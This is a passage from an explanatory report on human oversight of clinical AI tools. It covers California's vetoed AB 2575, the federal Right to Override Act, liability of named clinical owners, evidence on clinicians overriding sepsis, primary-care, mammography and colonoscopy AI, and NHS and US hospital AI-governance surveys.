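Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which addressed retaliation directly. Its author, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, told Capitol Weekly (*AB 2575*) that healthcare workers face a "double bind" because they can take the blame if they follow a faulty tool and risk retaliation if they override it. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text, which would have made two main changes.

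The first would have barred hospitals from retaliating against workers providing direct patient care "based solely on" their decision to override or rely on an AI output. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could have issued citations and sued. They would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow their employer's policies, except any that required them to defer to the AI.

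The second concerned lawsuits. A *superseding cause* is a later event that breaks the legal link between one party's fault and an injury. Suppose a patient's family sues the vendor of a faulty sepsis alert, and the vendor replies that the nurse should have overridden it. If a court treats her failure as a superseding cause, the vendor escapes liability. AB 2575 would have barred this defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the tool. The vendor could still have argued that the nurse shared the fault, and a jury might have assigned her, say, 30% of it.

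The bill did not apply this rule to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians who provide direct care. A doctor sued by a patient could still have argued that a colleague's failure to override was a superseding cause.

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system already cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the bill (*AB 2575*, 2026). After the veto, defendants can still try to blame the clinician who failed to override. They may not succeed, because courts generally ask whether the later event was foreseeable. Experiments with planted errors show that clinicians often follow wrong advice, so a vendor would find it hard to argue that the clinician's failure was unforeseeable.

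Nurses' unions supported AB 2575 and AB 1979. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, called nurses "the last line of defense" for patients. The unions wanted the law to protect nurses from employers and to stop companies from scapegoating them, which is the liability-sink argument applied to nursing.

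The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, joined the California Hospital Association, health plans and others in a coalition opposing the bill. Physicians' interests differ from nurses' here because some physicians run practices that choose and deploy these tools, and so could be defendants, and some are responsible for care that a nurse's override changes.

The coalition's letter to state senators, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), predicted that hospitals would face liability for correcting a clinician's error through peer review or discipline. The association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) gave the example of a clinician who wrongly overrides an accurate safety alert and harms a patient. Ortega replied that clinicians would still have to follow the standard of care.

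The final text supports Ortega more than the hospitals. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse who ignored obvious signs of sepsis, because the reason would have been her poor assessment and not the override alone. But the hospitals were right to raise wrongful overrides, because patients need someone to correct a nurse who repeatedly rejects accurate alerts. A hospital could do this fairly by asking what she examined and knew at the time, and by applying the same test to nurses who accept alerts.

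Sarah Rahman, a primary care doctor and chief medical information officer at Highland Hospital in Oakland, told Capitol Weekly that she agreed with the bill's intent but worried that regulating low-risk and high-risk tools together would create too much paperwork. State agencies estimated that administering and enforcing the bill would cost between $4.8 million and $10.6 million a year. Her comments and the estimates came before lawmakers removed a requirement for hospitals to give staff detailed information about each tool.

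Holland & Knight report that Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered the "solely" test impractical and believed the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. He praised the bill's goals and urged legislators to return to the subject.

The original bill prohibited retaliation "based on" an override. The Assembly committee narrowed this with the word "solely", a compromise in response to opponents' concerns. The narrower wording would have protected few people, since an employer can nearly always find a second reason. If a nurse overrode an alert and also completed her notes ten minutes late, her manager could cite the late notes as the reason for disciplining her.

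The second objection is harder to resolve. If a hospital claimed that it had disciplined a nurse for poor care, the Commissioner would have had to decide whether that was the real reason. The bill did not require the Commissioner to decide whether the nurse had met the standard of care, but it is difficult to judge the hospital's reason without some view of the care. A revised bill could have the Commissioner take advice from the nursing or medical board.

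In a release that Targeted News Service carried, National Nurses United said the veto gave hospitals "a green light" to discipline nurses who override unsafe AI. But according to Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills on the unions' list that day, and Reding called it "a historic day". The two he vetoed would have protected healthcare workers.

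Both sides argued mainly from examples and predictions. A few nurses' stories and a hypothetical override of a good alert cannot show how often hospitals punish correct overrides or fail to correct wrongful ones. Hospitals could help settle this by publishing anonymous counts of disciplinary cases that involved an AI output, with an independent judgement of whether each output was right.

### The federal Right to Override Act

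The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) is a broader bill that Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 9 October 2025. The Senate referred it to its health committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill would require employers to let health professionals override AI outputs "in a timely manner" whenever the professionals judge it appropriate for the patient and within their scope of practice. Employers would have to train staff in how and when to override. They would also have to set up a committee that meets at least every three months and has at least as many non-managers as managers, including union representatives where staff have a union.

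An employer could not punish a professional for an override that followed these rules. The bill does not use the word "solely", and it defines punishment broadly enough to include a worse work schedule, a bad performance review or the loss of a promotion. Fines could reach $76,987 per violation and $769,870 for repeat violations. Unlike AB 2575, the section on punishment does not protect a clinician who relied on the tool and turned out to be wrong.

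The bill would also bar hospitals from sharing data about an individual's overrides, or about a group small enough for readers to identify its members, except when informing the patient about a decision or in legal proceedings. Clinicians might override more freely if managers could not rank them by name. A plaintiff's lawyer could still obtain the records in a malpractice case.

These limits could make a named clinical owner's work harder. The bill expressly allows hospitals to review how well a tool performs, so an owner could count the overrides that involved dialysis patients. But if only two nurses work nights on a ward, a table of overrides by ward and shift would effectively identify them. The bill does not specify whether giving such a table to the owner counts as sharing it.

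### Whether a named owner can be liable

A physician who owns a sepsis alert may never meet the patients it harms, and the law is unsettled on whether they could sue her. Malpractice law mostly concerns clinicians and the patients they treat. A family could instead claim ordinary negligence, arguing that she agreed to monitor the tool and did so carelessly. A court would first have to decide whether she owed a duty to patients she had never treated.

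Suing the hospital would usually be simpler than suing the doctor. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and a hospital has more money than a doctor. But many American physicians are not hospital employees, and a doctor's malpractice insurance may not cover supervising software.

AB 2575 would have barred the superseding-cause defence for any defendant who "selected, or deployed" a tool, which might have included a physician owner who recommended buying it. The bill was vetoed, so no court will have to interpret those words.

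California's new SB 503 requires deployers, including healthcare providers, to monitor their tools. If a hospital assigns that monitoring to a named owner who fails to do it, her neglect could be evidence against the hospital and perhaps against her. Under AB 1979, also new in California, a licensing board could discipline a physician for letting AI perform work reserved for licensed professionals. The boards have not yet decided whether that could include an owner who knew staff were following a tool without reviewing its output.

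Monitoring also creates evidence. Suppose an owner's audit in March finds that the alert is prompting clinicians to give fluids to dialysis patients. She reports it, the committee does nothing, and a patient dies in June. Her report shows that the hospital knew, and it helps her if reporting was all she could do. If she could have protected patients by suspending the alert herself, she is easier to blame, because the family's lawyer will ask why she didn't.

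If courts held physician owners liable only for ignoring known faults, owners would have a reason not to audit their tools, because an audit report could show that they knew of a fault. Courts could prevent this by also treating a failure to carry out agreed audits as negligence.

Suspending a tool also creates legal risk, because a patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed while the alert is off could sue. An owner who expects more blame for switching off a good tool than for leaving a bad one running will wait too long to act, just as a nurse who expects more blame for overriding alerts than for following them will accept alerts she doubts. A hospital can reduce this pressure by agreeing in writing to cover an owner's legal costs and any damages for good-faith decisions, including suspending a tool that turns out to have been working properly.

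## What clinicians do with AI output in live care

In the experiments on wrong advice, researchers knew which outputs were wrong, but no patient could be hurt. Studies of tools in daily use involve real patients, and they address three questions: how often clinicians override the tool, whether those overrides are right, and whether patients do better. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

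The studies below all concern reviewing clinicians. None of them compares tools that have a named clinical owner with tools that don't.

### Prompt responses to sepsis alerts

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) looks for signs of sepsis in hospital records and alerts clinicians, who enter their own evaluation in the record. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS generated 31,591 alerts from 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, most of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

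Clinicians therefore did not confirm about 17,400 alerts, or 62% of those they evaluated. That is a high rate of disagreement, but sepsis tools raise many false alarms. An independent test of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model found that only 12% of its alerts were correct. We can't tell from the 62% whether clinicians were right to dismiss the TREWS alerts, because it is based only on their own conclusions. If a doctor dismissed an alert for a patient who did have sepsis, that alert would be counted in the same way as a false alarm.

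TREWS is better known for a mortality result from a study by Adams and colleagues of more than 590,000 patient encounters, described in the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The review attributes this difference to prompt action, but this was a cohort study. Patients were not randomly assigned to a fast or slow response, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

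Suppose the speed of the response makes no difference to survival. Half of 2,000 patients have obvious sepsis, and 10% of them die. The other half are harder to diagnose, perhaps because they have several illnesses, and 20% of them die. Clinicians respond promptly to 70% of the obvious cases and 40% of the harder ones.

| | Prompt response | Late response |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious sepsis | 700 patients, 70 deaths | 300 patients, 30 deaths |
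| Unclear cases | 400 patients, 80 deaths | 600 patients, 120 deaths |
| Mortality | 13.6% | 16.7% |

Mortality is 3 points lower after a prompt response, even though responding promptly saved nobody. Other differences could produce a similar gap. A short-staffed ward may answer alerts late and also do everything else late. A patient who dies two hours after an unanswered alert counts as a death without a prompt response, even if no response could have saved them. Confounding can also make prompt responses look less useful than they are, if clinicians rush to the sickest patients. Researchers can adjust for recorded severity of illness, but not for how obvious the case looked at the bedside.

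Comparing care with and without an alert avoids some of these problems. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). But hospitals that install an alert may also retrain staff and rewrite protocols, so the software may not account for the whole reduction.

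*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of the newer, data-driven alerts measured what happened to patients. One of the three was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the control group. The trial is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it does not show how often staff rejected bad alerts.

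### An AI tool that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, AI checks the clinician's work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. As the officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green light for no problem, yellow for a minor one or red for a critical one. The officer can accept, change or ignore its suggestions.

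Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer, Njeri, heard a whoosh in an infant's heart. She says she would have missed the problem on any other day and sent the child home, and she credits AI Consult with helping her. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The software reads only what the officer types, so it depended on her using a stethoscope.

An error by AI Consult does less direct damage than a wrong diagnosis shown to a doctor at the start. If the tool gives a green light to a bad prescription, the patient gets the same prescription they would have got without it. But officers may take less care once they expect the tool to catch their mistakes.

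Korom and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda's clinicians used the first version of its AI tool in only about 60% of visits. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background, so that clinicians didn't have to remember to consult it. Penda also audited 100 randomly selected cases during the early rollout, which is the kind of check a named clinical owner would make.

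Korom and colleagues studied the new version in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to OpenAI, which helped run the study.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of whether patients do better when clinicians have AI Consult. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

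Adjusting for the clinic and the officer reverses the direction of the result, giving 23% lower odds of failure in the AI group. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so chance could explain the difference. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 329 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 24, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic were more likely to need further care whoever treated them, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was.

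Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths.

The fall in errors in the earlier study and the uncertain result in the trial can both be right, because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician writes down, and some return even after perfect care. The trial added no incentives or enforcement to make officers follow the advice, so it can't show what coaching them would have achieved.

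### When officers rejected a red alert

The trial also provides something rare in live care, an independent judgement of the advice and of what clinicians did with it. Six family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the AI's advice as safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The trial's flow diagram shows how officers responded, and its counts fit the published totals in only one way:

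| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate (918) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral (40) | 6 (15%) | 25 (62%) | 9 (22%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Officers rejected bad advice slightly more often than good advice. They caught at least 40% of the bad advice, and could have caught as much as 79% if everyone who partly followed it left out the harmful part. The lower figure is within the range found in the planted-error experiments, even though the errors here arose naturally and made up only 4% of the advice.

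Officers rejected 232 pieces of advice, and the panel considered only 18 of those decisions justified. They rejected 206 pieces of sound advice and 17 unsafe ones. Like the lung pathologists, they made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

The panel judged officers' decisions unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. The officer had rejected the advice outright in only 214 of these, had partly followed it in 487, and had followed it completely in 15, so the 716 should not be read as a rate of bad overrides.

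The panel may also have been too hard on the officers. Its members did not examine the patients, and an officer might have had good reasons that were not in the notes, such as a patient who could not afford the test or had already tried the drug. The panel's physicians also saw the AI's advice, which could have swayed them.

The sample contained only red alerts, so it can't show how often the tool gave a dangerous plan a green light. Finding those cases would require reviewing green lights too, probably many of them.

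### Breast screening with AI

The largest randomised evidence on patients comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI software sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists look for cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main results for almost 106,000 women, half of whom had standard screening without AI.

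The trial's main outcome was *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish a reduction. It was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. The share of cancers found was higher with AI, and this difference was statistically significant. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists.

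These results measure the combined performance of the software, the radiologists and the rule for deciding who gets a second reader, so they do not give the radiologists' catch rate. The rate of 1.55 per 1,000 amounts to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group. In 60 of them, for example, the software might have marked a suspicious area that the radiologists dismissed, or it might have marked nothing and the radiologists agreed. Both patterns would produce the same trial result, but the first would call for more trust in the software and the second for less. A named clinical owner at a screening centre could tell them apart by looking up what the software had shown for each woman who later developed cancer.

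A hospital may not need the catch rate to decide whether to adopt this system, because women benefit from the performance of the whole system. But it does need the catch rate to predict what will happen if something changes. If the software starts missing a certain kind of tumour after an update, the hospital can't tell from the trial whether its radiologists will notice.

In MASAI, many women in the AI group had one radiologist read their mammograms instead of two, and the group did at least as well by these measures. This also suggests that more human review is not always safer. The trial does not show that using no radiologist would be just as safe, because at least one person read every mammogram.

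Other screening programmes keep both readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't, and recalled about the same share of women for more tests. But they chose when to use AI, so the women or the radiologists may have differed between the two groups.

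Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, tested an arrangement closer to Penda's. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and the AI acted as an extra reader that could send a case to further human review. This process found additional cancers. Several authors worked for the company that makes the software. Here too, a person makes the final decision and can dismiss a real cancer that the software flagged.

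### Whether the skill to override can decline

If regular use of AI weakens clinicians' ability to find problems unaided, their review of its output could become less effective each year, even if the rules stay the same.

A study in Poland suggests that doctors who get used to AI may become worse at colonoscopy without it. A standard measure of quality is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one *adenoma*, a bowel growth that can turn into cancer. Four centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, switching it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226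 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

A heavier workload might explain the drop in detection. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says that doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. He also doubts that clinicians with an average of 27 years' experience would lose skill in three months, and suggests they may just have changed their habits.

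The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. In a previous trial, this software raised detection by about 20%. The same gain here would have lifted the rate from 28.4%, where it stood without AI a few months earlier, to about 34%. The actual rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the earlier rate, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Something may have reduced detection across all examinations in the second period, with or without AI. The cause could be a loss of skill, but it could equally be heavier schedules or different patients. To separate these explanations, the researchers needed a comparison with similar centres that had the same surge of patients but no AI.

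The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. They could not measure how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped test the workload explanation. The average number of advanced adenomas, which matter most, was almost identical in the two periods, but these adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a real change. In their reply to published criticism, Budzyń and colleagues call the study hypothesis-generating.

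*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre in Japan for three years, with the software in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without the software did not decline. The follow-up was longer than in the Polish study, but it covered a single centre and excluded examinations by novices, whose skills may be the most vulnerable, so it does not settle whether clinicians lose skill by using the software.

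In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) studied US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites that got the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 that did not. They write that any effect on doctors' unaided skill "remains undetermined".

If the decline in Poland is real, it also matters to a named clinical owner deciding whether to suspend the software. Suspension would leave detection at about 22.4%, rather than returning it to the 28.4% recorded before the software arrived. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000, so suspending a faulty tool would do more harm than it would have done in the tool's first week.

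van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, which is not harmful in itself. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the software off, either on patients or in simulation. An owner could organise both. The separate measurements would also show what a suspension would cost before anyone had to order one.

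### Why true catch rates are rarely known

Live studies, unlike written cases, can show whether clinicians' errors harm patients. Penda's officers rejected 206 valid red alerts, and an experiment would have counted each rejection as a failure. In the clinics, those rejections were compatible with a treatment failure rate of about 2%.

But a live study seldom has an independent right answer for every case. Researchers can wait to see what happens to patients, but an interval cancer can take two years to appear, and by then the vendor may have replaced the software. Treatment can also hide whether the tool was right.

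Errors are also scarce. Penda's panel reviewed 1,000 alerts and found 42 with unsafe or inappropriate advice. At that rate, the panel would have had to review nearly 2,300 alerts to find the 96 or so errors needed to estimate a catch rate reasonably precisely. A hospital with one tool and a few busy specialists is unlikely to review that many.

Following up the cases that clinicians dismissed is more manageable. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* did this in a screening programme without AI. When two radiologists disagreed about a mammogram and then jointly decided it was normal, the woman had higher odds of a later cancer than if both had initially called it normal. A hospital could do the same for sepsis alerts by checking how many patients needed intensive care in the two days after a nurse dismissed one. This would find some mistaken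 overrides, but not the wrong alerts that staff accepted.

AI-written notes are especially hard to check because the note is usually the only record of what happened. Penda's officers could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the patient's record. When the panel rated notes from 2,000 visits, officers with AI Consult had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Agweyu and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of better care, but the panel could judge only what was written in the notes. Among patients with a fever, 76% got antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the control group, so prescribing changed much less than the notes did, at least in that small subgroup.

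In the simulation with AI-drafted patient messages, doctors missed most of the errors. The researchers could count them because they knew where each error was, but nobody knows that for a real consultation. If a patient mentions that she is on dialysis, the software leaves it out of the draft and the doctor signs the note, an auditor who reads the note will not notice the omission.

To measure the catch rate, the hospital would need a recording of the consultation, the AI's draft and the signed note. If 200 drafts contained 40 errors and 25 of them remained in the signed notes, doctors caught 15, or 38%. The auditor would also have to look for errors that doctors added while editing. The owner has to arrange this before the tool goes live, with patients' consent to keep the recordings, because the auditor can't check the note once the hospital deletes the audio and the draft.

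## Audits and surveys of named clinical ownership

Auditing accepted alerts, following up dismissed ones and comparing AI drafts with recordings take staff time. England is a good place to check whether hospitals provide that time, because its standards require NHS organisations to have a clinical safety officer, the nearest equivalent to a named clinical owner. American hospitals have no such requirement, but many report in a national survey who is accountable for evaluating their predictive AI.

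### Safety cases in the NHS

In February and March 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England for their study, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. Most of the organisations were hospital trusts and other care providers, but the list also included 10 ambulance trusts and 42 integrated care boards, which plan and pay for care in a region. The researchers asked how many digital health technologies each organisation used and how many of these had a safety case report from the manufacturer (under DCB0129), from the organisation itself (under DCB0160), or from both.

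Public bodies have a legal duty to answer such requests, so the response rate was higher than in most voluntary surveys. Of the 239 organisations, 204 replied and 178 said how many technologies they had deployed, a total of 14,747. A product used by 50 trusts counts as 50 deployments, because each trust has to assess the risks of its own.

Fewer organisations could say which of their technologies had safety case reports, so each percentage has its own, smaller total:

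| Safety case reports on file | Deployments | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Organisation's own only | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

The organisation's own report is the one that its clinical safety officer has to approve. Only about 22% of deployments had this report (the first and third rows combined). If the Nevada sepsis alert were a typical deployment in an English hospital, there would probably be no record that anyone had considered how it might affect a patient on dialysis.

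AI tools may have safety cases more often than these figures suggest. The researchers counted digital technology of every kind, from patient records to clerical software, and did not report AI separately. Many of the systems without reports are old, whereas AI tools are mostly recent. One trust said it started its safety process in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades.

A missing report also doesn't mean that a patient was harmed. The Digital Health Networks CSO Council, which represents clinical safety officers, has argued that systems with years of trouble-free use probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can stay hidden for years, as one did in a widely used risk calculator, and that staff often fail to report software problems. Both arguments are reasonable, and the study can't settle the matter because it didn't measure harm.

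Having a report does not make a tool safe. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reports, and they warn that some safety cases are lightly edited templates or copies of another organisation's work. A copied report would count as full compliance even if nobody had looked at the ward where staff use the tool.

### Reading the English figures

In the study, NHS organisations reported 5,982 technologies without any documented assurance. The study's best-known figure is more than 10,000, which Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* repeats. It comes from applying the 70% rate to all 14,747 deployments, including 6,211 from organisations that did not give a full breakdown. The share with neither report could be anywhere from about 41%, if all 6,211 had at least one, to about 83%, if none did. An organisation that can't find its safety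 cases probably has fewer of them, so the true share is more likely to be above 70% than below it.

The share with both reports is 17.3% in the published paper and 17.4% in the preprint, *Digitally Unsafe* (2025). The exact figure is 17.348%, so 17.3% is correct. The paper also gives 17.35%, which becomes 17.4% if rounded again.

Different ways of averaging produce larger differences. In the median organisation, 25.6% of technologies had both reports, and the mean across organisations was 34.7%, twice the 17.3% for all deployments together. Suppose one trust has both reports for 5 of its 10 technologies and another has them for 19 of its 190. The mean of the two trusts' compliance rates is 30%, but only 12% of their technologies comply. The English figures show the same pattern because organisations with many technologies tended to have lower compliance rates.

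Organisations also disagreed about what to count. Provider trusts reported between 3 and 1,115 technologies, and one organisation said only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records) were covered by the standards. Leaving technologies out of the count can make a trust look safer than it is. If a trust uses 100 technologies and has both reports for five, its compliance rate is 5%, but it rises to 100% if the trust counts only those five.

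Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, and 16 had no technology with both reports. Eight of the 13 were integrated care boards, which use few technologies. The other five were provider trusts, one of which had 50 technologies, the most of the five. If that trust's count was complete, this is evidence that a moderately large trust can comply fully.

Two of the four researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Oskrochi is a paid clinical safety officer for digital health companies, and Grimes founded a consultancy that sells clinical safety services. The counts came from the NHS, so this interest is more relevant to how alarming the researchers find them and to their proposal that hospitals train more officers and give them dedicated time.

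### How much time the officers have

In August 2026 the same team published a follow-up on clinical safety officers, *Unfit for the future?*. According to BMJ Group, its publisher, 163 organisations reported their officers' hours. The average was the equivalent of about one full-time officer per organisation, with 1.3 at NHS trusts and 0.4 at integrated care boards. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* gives the overall mean as 1.1 and the median as 1.0.

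These numbers probably overstate the time available. Comments from the organisations suggested that officers usually did safety work alongside other duties, and 22 organisations could not say how much time they spent implementing the standards. Eleven had made the role part of a senior leader's job, such as chief nurse or associate medical director. A chief nurse may well have the authority to get a dangerous tool switched off, but the researchers point out that people at this level have the least time to look for safety problems.

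The follow-up covers 211 replies and 14,848 technologies, compared with 204 and 14,747 in the original study. Seven late replies could account for both differences. The number of organisations claiming a legal exemption from answering also rose from 36 to 37, which fits this explanation. BMJ Group does not give a reason. The main results are the same in both.

By a rough calculation, officers have about 19 hours a year for each technology. This assumes that a full-time officer works 1,600 hours a year, which gives the average trust's 1.3 officers 2,080 hours for an average of 107 technologies. Those 19 hours have to cover hazard workshops, safety case reports, updates and incidents. One audit of a single alert's accepted outputs and overrides could take 38 hours, twice the time available.

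But a few very large trusts raise the average. The median trust reported 49 technologies and, with the same staffing, would have 42 hours a year for each. Officers can also spend more time on the riskiest tools. If the average trust gave half its officers' hours to 10 high-risk technologies, each would get 104 hours a year, enough for two such audits and some other work. The remaining 97 would get about 11 hours each. A trust could therefore supervise a handful of clinical AI tools properly with the staff it reports, but only if those officers spend their hours on safety.

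Integrated care boards offer weak evidence that officer time matters. They average 0.4 officers for about eight technologies, roughly four times as much officer time per technology as trusts have. Both safety case reports were in place for 40% of the boards' deployments, compared with 17% at trusts. But boards mostly don't treat patients, and their software may be simpler to assess. Comparing trusts with each other would be a better test. If trusts with more officer hours per technology also had more complete safety cases, the argument for protected time would be much stronger.

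*Digital clinical safety in the UK* (Digital Health Networks, 2025) describes similar problems, based on a 2024 survey of clinical safety officers (CSOs). Officers reported too little capacity, weak support from senior leaders and a poor understanding of their role. They also said pressure to finish quickly could turn compliance into a "tick-box" exercise. Ben Jeeves, who chairs the CSO Council, called the 2025 findings "alarming but not surprising" in Digital Health News. He expects the gap to remain if hospitals keep adding technology without adding officers in proportion.

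More hours may not be enough if officers lack expertise. Oskrochi and colleagues say that officers typically get 9 to 12 hours of training before they qualify, much of it online. In their experience, good officers also need enough clinical background to see how a tool fits into care, and enough confidence to challenge senior managers who want to buy or launch it.

Besides lack of time, the follow-up lists three other reasons for poor compliance: poor understanding of the standards, weak governance and ineffective checks. One organisation admitted that it did not request the manufacturer's safety case when buying software. A safety officer with more time could request the missing safety case for one product, but the organisation would keep buying others without them until it changed its purchasing rules.

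The researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers in England, to enforce the standards. Inspectors could easily check whether a safety case exists. To find out whether the officer does the job, they would have to ask what the officer had changed, such as a new control added because of a hazard or a launch delayed.

### Who evaluates AI in American hospitals

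The best American figures come from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association, which the federal government funds. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic records in 2024. The survey asked those hospitals who was accountable for evaluating it, and they could choose more than one answer:

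| Accountable for evaluating predictive AI | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| A clinical decision support committee | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

None of the answer options was a named clinician for each tool. Duke, which has a clinical owner for every tool, would have had to choose another option, perhaps department leaders. The answers therefore can't show how many American hospitals have named clinical owners. They also concern accountability for evaluating AI, which may not include the power to stop it.

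In the survey, 74% of hospitals chose more than one answer, and a quarter chose four. Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each have their own task in checking financial models. The survey results do not show whether a hospital's committee, executive and department heads divide the work this way or all have the same task.

### Testing for accuracy and bias

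The survey also covered how hospitals evaluate their predictive AI:

| Type of evaluation, 2024 | For any models | For all or most models | Respondent did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Very few hospitals said that they did no evaluation. When asked about monitoring after launch, 79% said yes, 18% did not know, and about 3% said no. The association wanted answers from whoever knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. So in nearly one hospital in five, that person did not know whether anyone was monitoring the AI. Clinicians may have been monitoring it without telling IT, but a hospital with a list of tools and their owners could easily have found out by asking the owners.

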